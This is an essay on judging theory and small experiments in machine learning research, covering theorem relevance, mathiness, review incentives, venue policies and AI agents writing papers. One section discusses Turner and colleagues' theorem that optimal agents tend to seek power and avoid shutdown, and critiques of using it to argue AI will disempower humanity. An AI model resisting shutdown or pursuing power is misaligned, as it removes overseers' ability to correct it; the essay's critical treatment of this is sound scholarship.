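A theorem is correct if its conclusion follows from its assumptions, and relevant if it gives us a reason to believe the claim it accompanies. Correctness is easier to check, and people often treat a correct theorem as if it were also relevant.

We can start judging a theorem's relevance by measuring whether its assumptions hold in the target system. If they hold only approximately, we also need some reason to think that small violations cause small errors. If they fail outright, the theorem no longer supports the claim, though the claim may still be true for another reason. For example, Kalra and Barkeshli found that three assumptions behind μP fail in real transformers, yet μP works.

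We can also test a result by putting realistic numbers into it. Rahimi and Recht admitted that their own theory did badly on this test. Their award-winning method speeds up algorithms that compare every pair of training examples. It gives each example D random features and estimates the similarity of two examples by averaging the products of their features. Their bound was tight, but it required tens of thousands of features when a few hundred were enough.

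A simple version of the calculation shows how this can happen. In a common form of the method, each product lies between −2 and 2, and a standard inequality limits the chance that the average is off by more than ε:

$$P(\text{error}>\epsilon)\le 2e^{-D\epsilon^2/8}$$

Ten thousand examples form about 50 million pairs. To be 99% sure that no pair is off by more than 0.1, the inequality requires about 18,400 features. But with 300 features, the typical error for a pair is already below 0.06. The bound covers every pair, while a classifier that adds up many similarities can tolerate many bad ones. So a bound that is tight for the worst case can still be a poor guide to how many features to use.

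Another check is whether the theorem is about the same quantity as the claim. The theorem on subliminal learning, for example, is about the direction of a training step, whereas people mostly want to know how strong the effect will be. It also helps to know whether the result holds under weaker assumptions, which is the theorist's form of robustness analysis. In the blog post *Precision is not accuracy*, the machine learning researcher John Langford complains that authors who badly want to prove that an algorithm works keep adding assumptions until the proof goes through. Langford also says that working out how to remove the assumptions often leads to a better algorithm.

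One commenter on the post suggested requiring authors to apply each theorem to the most reasonable setting that satisfies all its assumptions. Langford thought this would often be useful but wouldn't solve the problem, because authors could tailor a theorem to a single setting. Such tailoring would be harder if authors chose the setting before proving the theorem and took its sizes from a network that people actually train.

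### Mathiness

Lipton and Steinhardt use *mathiness*, a word borrowed from the economist Paul Romer, for writing that mixes formal and informal claims without making clear how they are connected. In such writing, vague definitions can hide problems in the theory while the equations make a weak argument look deep.

One symptom is the *spurious theorem*, which lends authority to a paper without supporting its main claims. Lipton and Steinhardt give an example from Steinhardt's own work, where a discussion of "staged strong Doeblin chains" had little to do with the paper's algorithm. They also cite the convergence theorem published with Adam. The theorem assumes convex losses, but the paper was about training neural networks, whose losses aren't convex. The proof was also wrong, but even a correct proof would have given little reason to expect Adam to work on neural networks.

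Other claims are neither clearly formal nor clearly informal. An influential paper argued that saddle points, which curve upwards in some directions and downwards in others, cause more trouble in training than poor local minima. As part of its evidence, it stated that in high dimensions all local minima of certain random functions are likely to have an error "very close" to the lowest possible. Lipton and Steinhardt point out that nobody can check this claim without a definition of "very close". They think the paper made its broader point more clearly than this claim, and also tested that point by experiment.

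A reader can often detect a spurious theorem by checking whether every claim in the paper would be just as well supported without it.

### A theorem about optimal policies

A theorem can also be correct and relevant to its own subject without directly supporting the claim people cite it for. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) studied an agent that moves between a finite number of states, each with a reward. A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in each state, and it is *optimal* if no other policy collects more reward. They asked which actions are optimal for most ways of assigning rewards.

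Suppose an agent can either be switched off for good or stay on and settle in one of two other states, and only the reward of the final state matters in the long run. Three different rewards can be assigned to the three states in six ways. The "off" state gets the highest reward in two of them, so staying on is optimal in the other four. With a thousand other states, being switched off is optimal in only 1 in 1,001 of the possible assignments.

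Turner and colleagues proved a general version of this for environments with the right symmetries. They defined *power* as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and showed that keeping options open tends to increase power and to be optimal. In Pac-Man, for example, dying leads to a single "game over" state while survival leads to thousands of others, so for most reward functions, it is optimal not to die immediately.

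The result is about optimal policies in finite environments that the agent can observe completely. Trained networks are rarely optimal, and designers don't choose rewards at random. Turner and colleagues acknowledged both limits, though they expected their main conclusions to generalise. They also cautioned that their results "do not mathematically prove that hypothetical superintelligent AI agents will seek power".

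People have nevertheless cited the theorem to support claims about the AI systems developers will actually train. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, distinguishes three claims: that power would help with many goals, that many agents will pursue it, and that they will do so to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Thorstad would find money useful for many purposes but wouldn't rob a bank to get it, even with no risk of being caught, because other things matter too. The argument for catastrophe depends on the third and strongest claim, which Thorstad argues the theorems don't establish.

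Turner has since called the focus on optimal policies "misleading as an alignment frame", where alignment means making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Turner also regrets the thousands of hours the work took, but still considers the paper well written within its scope.

In a sequel, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli weakened the assumptions to cover decision-makers ranging from optimal to random, as well as some that learn. This is an improvement because it shows that the tendency doesn't depend on perfect optimisation. But counting reward functions or goals still doesn't show which ones training will produce, so researchers need evidence about training to predict what trained systems will do. For example, most functions that fit a training set perfectly do badly on new examples, yet training usually finds one that does well.

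### What a machine-checked proof adds

Lean is a programming language in which people can write definitions, theorems and proofs. A small core program checks that every step follows from the ones before, so a reader who trusts that program doesn't have to take the algebra on trust. Lean would not have accepted the mistaken 2014 proof about Adam. Machine checking is particularly useful for long proofs, whose details few reviewers have time to follow.

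Lean can't check whether a formal statement means what its authors intended. In its standard library, dividing by zero gives zero, so a familiar-looking formula may behave unexpectedly when its denominator is zero. If the assumptions contradict one another, any conclusion can be proved from them, because no case satisfies them. Authors can guard against this by proving that at least one realistic case meets the assumptions.

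Checking a proof by machine also doesn't show that the theorem is relevant. Lean would accept a correct proof that Adam fails at β₂ = 0.1, whether or not anyone uses that setting. A theorem about exact numbers doesn't cover rounding errors, such as the one behind the training collapse in Rahimi's talk. But with a machine-checked proof, reviewers can spend their time on the definitions and assumptions, where the remaining mistakes are likely to be.

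### What NeurIPS asks for

The NeurIPS (2026) reviewer guidelines cover some of these standards. Reviewers judge whether the evidence supports a paper's claims and whether the authors are honest about its weaknesses. For theory papers, the main criterion is correctness, and reviewers shouldn't penalise a paper for having no experiments. This exemption is reasonable for a theorem presented as mathematics, but not for one presented as evidence about real networks.

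Reviewers are also told to weigh assumptions against the novelty of the result and the norms of the existing literature. This is a weaker test than measuring whether an assumption holds, because an assumption can be normal in the literature and still be false of every network in use. If a paper's main contribution is a negative result, the result has to be surprising and the paper has to explain it through deeper analysis.

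Authors also fill in a checklist, which in recent years has included questions about whether they state all their assumptions, provide complete proofs, describe their training settings and report error bars. These questions are mostly about disclosure, so an author can answer yes to all of them after running only three seeds, tuning one experimental condition more than the other and never looking for a setting where the effect vanishes.

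### Should every result meet every standard?

Strict standards can stifle exploration. Someone with a new idea may lack the resources for 64 runs per arm and may not yet know which control matters. LeCun made a related point when he warned against insisting on guarantees. NeurIPS partly allows for this with a category for highly original ideas too broad for one paper to validate, though it still expects strong support for the claims.

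The standard should depend on the claim. A single bug-free run is enough to show that an effect can occur. Showing what causes it takes a control, equal tuning and enough random seeds. Speculation is fine if it is labelled. For example, Lipton and Steinhardt praise the paper that introduced dropout (randomly switching off units during training) for keeping its comparison with sexual reproduction in a separate section called "Motivation".

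This works only if readers don't extend the claim beyond what the paper states, and they often do. Turner and colleagues put the word "optimal" in their title, but people still cited the theorem in arguments about systems that aren't optimal.

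## Do research incentives discourage simple experiments and theorems?

It takes time to run 64 seeds, tune every arm equally and look for the point where an effect stops. Many researchers think reviewers give little credit for this work and prefer higher benchmark scores, larger models and harder proofs. Authors therefore add scale, mathematics or an application to papers whose value lies in their simplicity, or don't write such papers.

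The view that research incentives discourage simple work combines two claims, one about what reviewers prefer and one about how authors respond. Authors might pad their papers to satisfy a preference that few reviewers have. There is plenty of testimony for both claims but little measurement.

### How a simple paper acquires extra parts

The pressure starts with careers because, according to *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker, 2026), hiring committees, funders and promotion panels treat acceptance at ICLR, one of the field's main conferences, as evidence that a paper is good. The paper assumes that a review takes about three hours. In that time, a reviewer can see that a proof is long or a benchmark score is high, but can rarely work out whether a small result will transfer to large networks.

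John Langford makes a similar point about theory in *Precision is not accuracy*. He writes that reviewers almost always prefer a precise treatment of slightly the wrong problem to a less precise treatment of the right one, because precision is easier to check. A commenter on the post had submitted a paper to COLT, a learning theory conference. The reviewers called it beautiful and its results interesting, but rejected it, partly because the results didn't seem hard enough to prove. The commenter thought the paper would have been accepted with a more difficult proof of the same results.

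In another post, *Complexity Illness*, Langford reports that several people got a rejected paper accepted after adding useless mathematics to it. Langford also guesses that 90% of submissions exactly fill the page limit, because authors fear that reviewers won't take a shorter paper seriously. One commenter quotes a COLT review: "Nice paper; arguably technically a little light."

In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, Zachary Lipton recalls similar advice from early in his PhD, when an experienced post-doc said that a paper needed more equations. The post-doc was describing how reviewing works, not endorsing it. Lipton and Steinhardt suspect that the field's rapid growth has made this worse, because inexperienced reviewers are more easily fooled by spurious theorems and overworked ones rely on checklists. They also blame the press, as well as investors, who have sometimes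 funded a startup because of a single paper.

Methods get more complicated for a related reason. Suppose a researcher tries three ideas and only one helps. An honest paper would present one simple idea and two negative results. A paper that combined all three ideas without testing them separately would report the same improvement and look more inventive. Lipton and Steinhardt think reviewers should prefer the honest paper. They suggest reviewers ask whether they might have accepted a paper if its authors had done a worse job.

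Other authors add an application. Simon and colleagues write that it is easy to feel pressure to add some engineering benefit to a scientific paper, and that doing so usually dilutes the science without affecting practice. They warn that "the conference system tends to reward technical complexity and undervalue simplicity", but advise newcomers to value simplicity anyway.

Research incentives may most discourage experiments that neither prove a theorem nor improve an application. Nakkiran and Belkin (2022), in *Incentivizing Empirical Science in Machine Learning*, argue that the main conferences don't treat such work as fully legitimate. The latest calls for papers from NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR at the time did not include it, they write, and reviewers often want a theoretical justification even when the experiments are a contribution in themselves. They cite *Winner's Curse?* (2018), by D.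 Sculley, Rahimi and colleagues, for the claim that a paper often has to beat the best previous result. Herrmann and colleagues (2024), in *Why We Must Rethink Empirical Research in Machine Learning*, completely agree with Nakkiran and Belkin. Anyone can check the calls for papers, but the claims about reviewers rest on experience, and Nakkiran and Belkin themselves call the problem "folklore".

Authors may have reason to pad their papers with a large experiment even if most reviewers don't care about complexity, because one unhappy reviewer can matter a great deal. Suppose, for illustration, that each of three reviewers independently has a 20% chance of objecting to the lack of a large model. There is then a 49% chance that at least one will object. Arbuzov and colleagues looked at ICLR papers with a single rating at least two points below all the others. The conference accepted 53% of these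 papers if the low rating rose after the authors replied, but 19% if it didn't. The records don't show whether the higher ratings caused the acceptances.

### A call to put ideas first

*Ideas Should be the Center of Machine Learning Research* (Diaz-Rodriguez, 2026), an ICML position paper, gives the fullest recent version of the complaint. It argues that the field rewards engineering that improves benchmark scores and theory about idealised settings. Reviewers treat size and difficulty as signs of depth, which Diaz-Rodriguez calls the *complexity premium*. This favours large laboratories, which can have one team run big experiments while another proves theorems.

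Diaz-Rodriguez wants a return to the hypothesis-driven work of physics and biology. Researchers would start with an *idea*, a claim of limited scope about how or why a system behaves as it does, usually worked out in a simplified setting. They would derive a *signature*, a measurable pattern that should appear in modern networks if the idea is right. Then they would design an experiment to look for that pattern, with a control in which it should be absent.

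Three well-known results serve as examples:

| Idea from a simple setting | Signature in larger networks |
|---|---|
| Very wide networks train like their linear approximations | Early in training, predictions follow the linear approximation, more closely in wider networks |
| On separable data, gradient descent drifts towards the boundary with the widest gap between classes | The gap, suitably scaled, keeps growing after training error reaches zero |
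| Training on blends of two examples and their labels (*mixup*) makes a network behave more linearly between examples | Outputs change roughly in proportion to the blend |

These examples show that the method works. They are poor evidence that the field suppresses such work, since leading conferences published all three.

Diaz-Rodriguez uses a hypothetical study of "topic inertia" to show how reviewers might react. A theory about a single attention layer suggests that the longer a prompt is, the more closely a language model will stick to the prompt's topic. The study gives three older open models prompts of 10 to 200 tokens and measures how similar each continuation is to its prompt. Similarity rises with prompt length in all three models, but not in a simple recurrent network, which has no attention. Imagined reviewers ask why the study stopped at 200 tokens, why it didn't use the newest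 models, whether the finding improves a benchmark score, and why there was only one measure of similarity. Diaz-Rodriguez regards these questions as demands for resources or needless extra work.

The benchmark question does miss the point, but some of the others are reasonable. A longer prompt gives more information about its topic, so any competent language model might stay closer to it, whatever the mechanism. The comparison with the recurrent network can't rule this out, because that network is also a much weaker language model. Adding a second measure of similarity would take little extra work, since it could use the text the models had already produced. And 200 tokens is a very short prompt if the claim is about language models in general. The real study that inspired the example, by Jia and Diaz-Rodriguez, appeared at NeurIPS.

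### What researchers have measured

The most direct measurement comes from *Adapting Text Embeddings for Causal Inference* (Veitch, Sridhar and Blei, 2019), which analysed 11,778 computer science papers from 2007 to 2017. Papers with theorems had an acceptance rate 21 percentage points higher than those without. After adjustment for features of the text such as subject and writing quality, the estimated effect of a theorem was still 16 to 18 points.

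This supports the belief that mathematics helps, but the adjustment works only if the text reveals everything that affects both the use of theorems and acceptance. If people who prove theorems also tend to choose better problems, and the text doesn't fully reflect this, the estimate is too high. The study also doesn't separate useful theorems from spurious ones. A cleaner test would send reviewers two versions of the same paper, one with an irrelevant theorem added. In a similar experiment in 2012, Kimmo Eriksson added a meaningless equation to the abstract of a paper in anthropology or sociology and showed it to 200 people with postgraduate degrees. Readers tended to rate the abstract with the equation more highly, but those with degrees in mathematics, science, technology or medicine did not, so the result may not apply to machine learning reviewers.

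Birhane (2022), in *Automating Ambiguity*, describes how a team studied the values expressed in 100 of the most cited NeurIPS and ICML papers of 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019 by annotating more than 3,500 sentences. Performance was the most common value, present in 87% of the papers, according to *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* (2022). The team didn't compare these papers with rejected ones, so the results show how researchers present successful papers but not whether reviewers would have rejected those papers without the performance claims.

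*Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields* (Jiang, August and colleagues, 2025) used word lists to look for ten values, including simplicity, in 226,600 abstracts from 2013 to 2022. Mentions of simplicity declined in theoretical computer science, perhaps because the theories became more complex. This method can also miss simple papers whose abstracts don't describe them as simple.

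Studies of peer reviews give a more favourable picture. *What Makes a Scientific Paper be Accepted for Publication?* (Fytas, Rizos and Specia, 2021) found that originality, clarity and substance were the main qualities that led ICLR reviewers to recommend acceptance. *What Drives Paper Acceptance?* (Jung, Pyeon and Heo, 2025), which covered over 28,000 ICLR submissions, found that clearer writing went with higher chances of acceptance. *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process* (Kargaran, Nikeghbal and colleagues, 2025) found that reviewers criticised low-rated papers for flaws in writing, experiments and methods, and praised high-rated ones for novelty and sound methods. Its classification of weaknesses includes experiments on toy data only, but also overly complicated models.

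These results are evidence against the idea that reviewers simply reward obscurity, but they don't show that reviewers judge simple work fairly. A clearly written paper can still contain a needless theorem, and a simple idea may look unoriginal once someone has explained it well.

Reviewers' priorities may also be changing. Gusev (2026, *Twice-Told Critiques*) found that complaints about clarity fell from 24% of criticisms in ICLR reviews in 2020–2022 to 10% in those for the 2027 conference, while requests for more experiments rose. AI-written reviews may be part of the reason. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) searched for stock criticisms that would fit almost any paper, such as a call for more comprehensive analysis or real-world datasets. Each one appeared in a Llama model's reviews of between 9 and 37 of 50 papers, and in a GPT model's reviews of at most 8.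 None appeared more than 14 times in 192 human reviews. Asking for real-world data makes little sense if the authors chose artificial data so that they could control it.

### Rejected for simplicity, or by chance?

Reviewers disagree so much that an author can learn little from a single rejection. Arbuzov and colleagues fitted a statistical model to ICLR's first-round ratings and estimated that the ratings from two readings of the same paper had a correlation of 0.27 for the 2023 conference and only 0.19 for 2027. When they simulated the 2027 conference twice with different reviewers, only 47% of the papers accepted the first time got in again. At NeurIPS in 2021, two separate committees reviewed the same 882 papers. Discussion among reviewers hardly brought the committees closer together, as the correlation between their average scores rose only from 0.575 to 0.586.

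This weakens the story about adding useless mathematics. In the simulation, a paper at the acceptance threshold had about a 40% chance of getting in, and it would have the same chance if resubmitted unchanged to a similar conference. Many rejected papers would therefore be accepted after their authors added mathematics, even if the mathematics had no effect. The conferences Langford had in mind may have been less noisy, though. To measure the effect, we would have to compare papers with added mathematics to similar ones that were resubmitted unchanged.

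Noise in peer review doesn't rule out a bias against simple work. Arbuzov and colleagues define a paper's quality as whatever its reviewers' judgments have in common. If all reviewers shared a taste for complexity, complexity would count as quality in this model.

### When asking for more is fair

Some simple papers have won major awards. ICLR gave best-paper awards to the random-label paper, the counterexample to Adam and the paper on winning tickets, and NeurIPS gave an award for new directions to Nagarajan and Kolter's paper on uniform convergence. Nakkiran and Belkin acknowledge that purely theoretical papers often win such prizes. But these awards don't show how many equally good papers reviewers rejected or researchers never wrote. Some of the winning papers also contained more than the simple result. The random-label paper included experiments on ImageNet, and the counterexample to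 Adam came with a new optimiser.

Reviewers can reasonably ask for a larger experiment when authors claim that their result holds in larger models, since an effect can shrink as models grow, as the importance of induction heads did. But if a paper only refutes a general statement, one small counterexample is enough, and asking for a larger experiment is unreasonable. We therefore can't measure how often reviewers are unfair by counting how often they ask for more experiments.

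Diaz-Rodriguez considers the objection that researchers can unconsciously tune a small, targeted experiment until it confirms the explanation they favour, whereas benchmarks are harder to manipulate. Diaz-Rodriguez replies that explicit predictions and negative controls can make targeted experiments just as rigorous. That is true if researchers state their predictions before they see the results, but a reviewer usually can't tell whether they did.

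Another objection is that unequal resources are a problem for funding policy and shouldn't affect what counts as good evidence. Diaz-Rodriguez answers that the two are linked, because standards that exclude many researchers also harm knowledge. This is a good reason not to demand experiments irrelevant to a paper's claim, but it doesn't justify accepting weaker evidence about large models from people who can't afford to train them.

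Small studies can also overwhelm reviewers because they take so little time and money to produce. ICLR had 40,458 papers under review for 2027, up from 18,791 the year before, though Arbuzov and colleagues can't say why. With about three reviews per paper, reviewers spend roughly nine hours in total on each one, which may be longer than a small experiment took to run. Requiring large experiments would reduce the number of submissions, but it would exclude researchers based on their funding rather than the quality of their ideas.

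### How computing costs affect the choice of topic

Reviewers may push researchers towards large experiments, but limited budgets push many of them towards small ones. A university group that can't afford to train a large model has to find questions it can study in a small one. The group may then choose a toy model because it can afford one, even if the model is a poor test of the question.

As a result, researchers may publish many papers about effects that appear quickly in small networks and few about effects that appear only in large ones, so the number of small studies of an effect is a poor guide to how much it matters in practice. Authors who could only run small experiments also have a motive to exaggerate how well their results transfer to the models people use, since that makes their work seem more important.

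Together, the two pressures can produce a worse experiment than either would alone. Suppose a group wants to compare two designs and has enough computing for two training runs with a billion weights. By Lourie and colleagues' accounting, the same computing would cover 128 runs with 134 million weights. With 64 runs per design, the group would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation. If a reviewer insists on a billion weights, the group can train each design only once, and it won't know whether a difference of that size came from the designs or from the random seeds. The larger experiment is better only if the group expects an effect big enough to stand out in a single pair of runs.

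## What have conferences and journals changed, and what does AI-produced research change?

Some conferences and journals have changed their instructions to reviewers so that simple work is judged more fairly, and others have created a separate place for it. Many of these changes date from 2025 or 2026, so there is still little evidence of their effects. AI has also made small experiments and proofs much easier to produce.

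### Five kinds of paper at NeurIPS

Authors who submitted to the main track of NeurIPS in 2026 had to choose one of five contribution types. Reviewers use the same form for all five but get different guidance on how to apply it, and authors can't switch type later. NeurIPS (2026) illustrates each type with earlier papers, several of them familiar:

| Type | Guidance for reviewers | Example |
|---|---|---|
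| General | The ordinary criteria; most papers belong here | Frankle and Carbin's winning tickets |
| Theory | Judge mainly correctness; don't demand experiments | The neural tangent kernel |
| Use-Inspired | The problem must come from real users outside the field | A method for estimating the height of forests |
| Concept & Feasibility | Expect a highly original idea, too broad for one paper to validate | Capsule networks, tested on variants of MNIST |
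| Negative Results | Expect a surprising result, explained by deeper analysis | The random-label experiment |

The Negative Results type mainly helps people who have a counterexample. Reddi and colleagues published their counterexample with a new optimiser, but NeurIPS now tells reviewers that a negative result doesn't need to come with a remedy. The result must still contradict a popular belief about something many people care about. A paper that carefully shows that an effect disappears outside a narrow range of settings therefore qualifies only if people had expected the effect to hold more widely.

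NeurIPS has no separate paper type for a small experiment with a positive result. It puts the winning-tickets paper under General because the paper's contributions aren't theoretical. There it would compete with papers like the other General example, a large image-segmentation model. The general guidance treats better understanding as a contribution, and insight into existing methods as equal in value to new methods. But it doesn't specify when a toy setting is the right choice, so a reviewer can still ask for a bigger model.

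The official descriptions of Concept & Feasibility conflict, so it is unclear whether an early toy result fits. The main-track handbook from NeurIPS (2026) describes a risky idea "with preliminary results", while the reviewing guidelines call for strong support and place partly supported ideas in workshops.

NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) reports that the main track accepted 5,290 of 21,575 papers (24.5%) in 2025, before the types existed. Comparing that figure with acceptance rates for each type wouldn't show whether the guidance works, because authors choose the type and some types may attract better papers. A better test would give some reviewers the special guidance and others the general guidance for the same papers. NeurIPS already runs randomised experiments on its reviewing, but the 2026 experiment is about how reviewers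 use language models.

### A journal that doesn't ask for importance

*Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR), a free online journal, goes further. Under TMLR's *Acceptance Criteria*, reviewers judge whether convincing evidence supports the claims, and whether some of the journal's readers would be interested in the findings and could understand them. If reviewers are unsure whether any readers would be interested, they should assume some would be. Reviewers may not reject a paper because its method isn't new or doesn't beat a benchmark record.

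If the evidence falls short of the claims, authors can either run more experiments or reduce the claims. Reducing the claims suits minimal experiments very well, because an author who has shown an effect in a network with 96 weights can claim just that, and a reviewer then has no grounds for demanding tests on a network with a billion weights.

In 2024, TMLR accepted 51% of submissions, or 69% excluding those withdrawn by authors or rejected by editors without review. The median time to a decision on a conference-length paper was 97 days, compared with 126 at NeurIPS. The high acceptance rate may reflect TMLR's criteria, but people may also send it different kinds of papers. The figures don't show how simple papers fared.

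A journal paper may help a career less than a conference paper, so in October 2025 TMLR joined a scheme that lets authors present journal papers at NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR. According to TMLR's *Submission Guidelines and Editorial Policies*, authors qualify through a selective certificate, which depends partly on whether the editor and reviewers think the work suits a conference. Judgments of importance, which TMLR excludes from its acceptance decisions, can therefore affect who gets to present. Few papers take this route. NeurIPS (2026) lists 88 papers in this year's journal track, and the 64 from TMLR equal about 1% of the number of papers the main track accepted in 2025.

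### Replications

The Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge began at ICLR in 2018 as an invitation to repeat published experiments. Its eighth edition is an official track at NeurIPS 2026, with presentations in Sydney this month. NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026* (2026) says that failures to reproduce a result are as valuable as confirmations. It also invites studies that extend a finding to new data or architectures, so the track is well suited to testing whether a result from a toy model transfers.

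TMLR must first accept a paper, and the organisers then check only that it fits the track. To certify a paper as a reproducibility study, TMLR requires more than a repeat of the original experiment, such as extra baselines or ablations. NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers* calls the arrangement an experiment and limits it to claims published since 2025, so someone who found another flaw in the 2014 proof about Adam would have to publish it elsewhere.

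### A track for refutations

A reproducible result can still mislead people. *Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of *model collapse*, the prediction that generative models will rapidly get worse as they train on the output of earlier ones. The papers behind the prediction assumed that each new model trains only on its predecessor's output, and repeating their experiments under that assumption would have confirmed the results. When other researchers mixed in real data, as developers would, the models degraded little or not at all.

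Schaeffer and colleagues argue that conferences have no good way to correct such papers. Journals can attach a correction or force a retraction, but most conferences leave both to the authors. Critics therefore write blog posts or don't publish their criticism at all. One researcher found that a new optimiser had beaten only a badly tuned baseline, but reported this only on Twitter because, they said, the field wouldn't value a paper about it.

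In the proposed track, reviewers would judge whether a critique is rigorous, constructive and aimed at a central claim. The conference would link each accepted critique to the paper it criticises, and the original authors could respond during review.

One objection is that main tracks already publish important refutations, such as the batch normalisation paper by Santurkar and colleagues. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that refutations are harder to get accepted, because reviewers often don't care about the earlier work or are connected to it, though they admit their evidence is largely anecdotal. Others may worry that the track would attract petty or hostile submissions, or that some refutations would themselves be wrong. The proposed criteria and the right of reply should reduce both problems, but would add work for reviewers.

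The proposal would probably help least with modest corrections. Reviewers would consider the criticised paper's influence, so a correction to a little-known paper would have trouble being accepted. This is a sensible use of reviewers' time, but NeurIPS applies a similar standard to negative results, so the new track would partly duplicate an existing option.

### Workshops for small experiments

Workshops, the smaller meetings held alongside conferences, have been more welcoming. ICML's 2025 workshop *Methods and Opportunities at Small Scale (MOSS)* asked for insights gained with limited computing and did not require papers to beat the best existing performance. It encouraged authors to submit a notebook of code that reviewers could run in about three hours on a free online service. Reviewers could then change part of an experiment and see the effect, which is rarely possible with a large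 model.

The 2026 edition, at the language-modelling conference COLM, had one track for work that runs on the free service and another for models with up to 3 billion weights, with a soft limit of 10²⁰ operations per run. By the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token, that is enough to train the largest allowed model on about 5.6 billion tokens. Because all the experiments are small, reviewers have less reason to treat size as a sign of quality.

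ICLR 2026 hosted a workshop on scientific methods for understanding deep learning (Sci4DL). One of its talks, *Less Data, Faster Training* (Liu, 2026), reported that networks sometimes need less computation to learn an algorithmic task from a small dataset than from a large one. Liu attributes this to chance biases in small samples, which let the weights in each layer grow at a suitable rate, and supports the explanation with theory and interventions.

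MOSS has no formal proceedings, so authors can publish the same work elsewhere later. This makes it a good place to try out an idea, but a paper there probably counts for less with a hiring committee.

### When agents do the work

AI *agents*, language models that carry out tasks using tools such as a code editor, can now do much of the work behind a small paper. The Tokyo company Sakana AI had its system choose hypotheses, run experiments and write papers, and people picked the three best. In 2025, Sakana submitted these to an ICLR workshop on unexpected negative results, with the organisers' agreement. One received scores of 6, 7 and 6 out of 10, enough for acceptance, and Sakana then withdrew it as planned.

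The successful paper reported a minimal experiment, which added a penalty to a small recurrent network's training to help it handle new combinations of familiar parts. In tests on artificial arithmetic problems, the penalty didn't help. Sakana itself judged none of the three papers good enough for the main conference, and noted that workshops accept a much larger share of submissions. The episode therefore showed that an AI system could produce a passable small study, after some human selection.

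Agents have improved a great deal since then. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed without help 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Many toy experiments consist of a few tasks of about this length. Theorems are also getting easier to produce. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that the mathematician Paul Erdős made in 1946, and most theorems about toy models are far easier than that.

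Models are much worse at judging which research is worth doing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) asked models to choose the better proposal in each of 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals. The best model agreed with experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans. *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...* (Sarah Wang, November 2026) describes a rerun in which two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it.

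Random guessing on 92 pairs would usually score between 40% and 60%, so even the best model was barely distinguishable from chance, and the newer models may not be worse. The gap between models and humans is more convincing. The test measures agreement with experts, who can be wrong about which projects will succeed, and proposals for safety research may be harder to compare than toy experiments. Still, these results don't suggest that developers can leave the choice of questions to a model.

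### Rules for AI-written papers

Reviewers were already overloaded. Jessica (2026) reports in *Treating AI review like the contentious policy design problem it is* that TMLR used to receive 500 submissions about every 60 days and now receives that many every 19. Jessica describes a "review death spiral", in which overworked reviewers make noisier decisions, which encourages people to submit sloppy papers in the hope of getting lucky.

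Suppose a weak paper has a 10% chance of acceptance. Someone who submits ten such papers has a 65% chance of getting at least one accepted, while someone limited to two has a 19% chance. TMLR now limits how many papers an author can submit each year. The limit is two if all are single-author, or up to nine if each has nine authors, and it doubles for reviewers and editors.

Rules about AI use differ even within NeurIPS. The main track lets authors use any tool, holds them responsible for every word and reference, and doesn't allow an AI system to be an author. Authors must describe how they used agents if this was an important or unusual part of the method. The track for position papers, which argue for a point of view, required people to write the text themselves. NeurIPS (2026) reports that the chairs rejected 178 submissions to that track, or 18.4%, for breaking this rule, and asked for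 evidence that another 123 had complied.

The chairs relied heavily on Pangram, a program that estimates which passages an AI wrote. It flagged at least half of the text in 70.5% of the position papers, up from 28.5% in 2025. In samples from the evaluations and datasets track, the share rose from 5.6% to 43.7%.

Other venues rely more on human judgment. In 2026, ICLR used detectors only to point area chairs to suspicious papers, and acted only if a chair found concrete evidence of a problem. It also checked automatically for references to nonexistent papers. TMLR allows AI assistance but says that a paper produced with little or no human involvement is unlikely to meet its criteria, at least with current systems.

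Reviewers have broken the rules too. ICML's *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (2026) reports that 506 reviewers used language models after agreeing not to. Authors had to supply a reviewer and answer for that person's conduct, so ICML rejected 497 papers.

Most of these rules are about who wrote the text. A person can write up an experiment that an agent designed and ran, and detectors will not catch this. Careful work by a person may also be described in text written by a model. For a minimal experiment, it matters more whether the control could have failed and how many set-ups the agent tried before the one in the paper. Venues could ask for the agent's full record of runs, which is easier to keep than a record of everything a person tried.

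### More replication or more clutter?

Cheap AI agents could make the standards above much easier to meet. An agent can do the repetitive work of running 64 seeds, tuning both arms of an experiment equally, and looking for the settings where an effect disappears. It can also try to prove a theorem under weaker assumptions, and a proof checker can verify any proof it finds.

The same agents can also produce false results in bulk. Suppose they test 1,000 ideas about small networks, of which 50 are true, with an 80% chance of detecting a true effect and a 5% chance of a false alarm. They will report about 40 true effects and 48 false ones. Requiring replication would remove most of the false ones. If the agents repeat all 88 experiments with fresh seeds and keep only those that succeed again, about 32 true effects and two false ones will remain.

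But it doesn't show which of those 32 effects matter outside the toy network. Agents can also test each effect in a small pretrained model, but this takes more computing, and the effects that appear there too may still not bear on any question researchers had. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, which few university groups could afford. Cheap experiments may therefore narrow the gap between rich and poor laboratories less than advocates of small-scale research hope.

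Which outcome prevails will depend largely on what reviewers reward. Between 2007 and 2017, computer science papers with theorems had a clear advantage, perhaps partly because a difficult proof was a sign of skill and effort. A proof is a much weaker sign of either if an AI agent can produce it in an afternoon. If reviewers keep rewarding difficulty, authors will submit more difficult theorems, whether or not they are useful. If reviewers instead ask what we can learn from a theorem or experiment about the networks people use, authors will have a reason to spend the time they save on answering that question.
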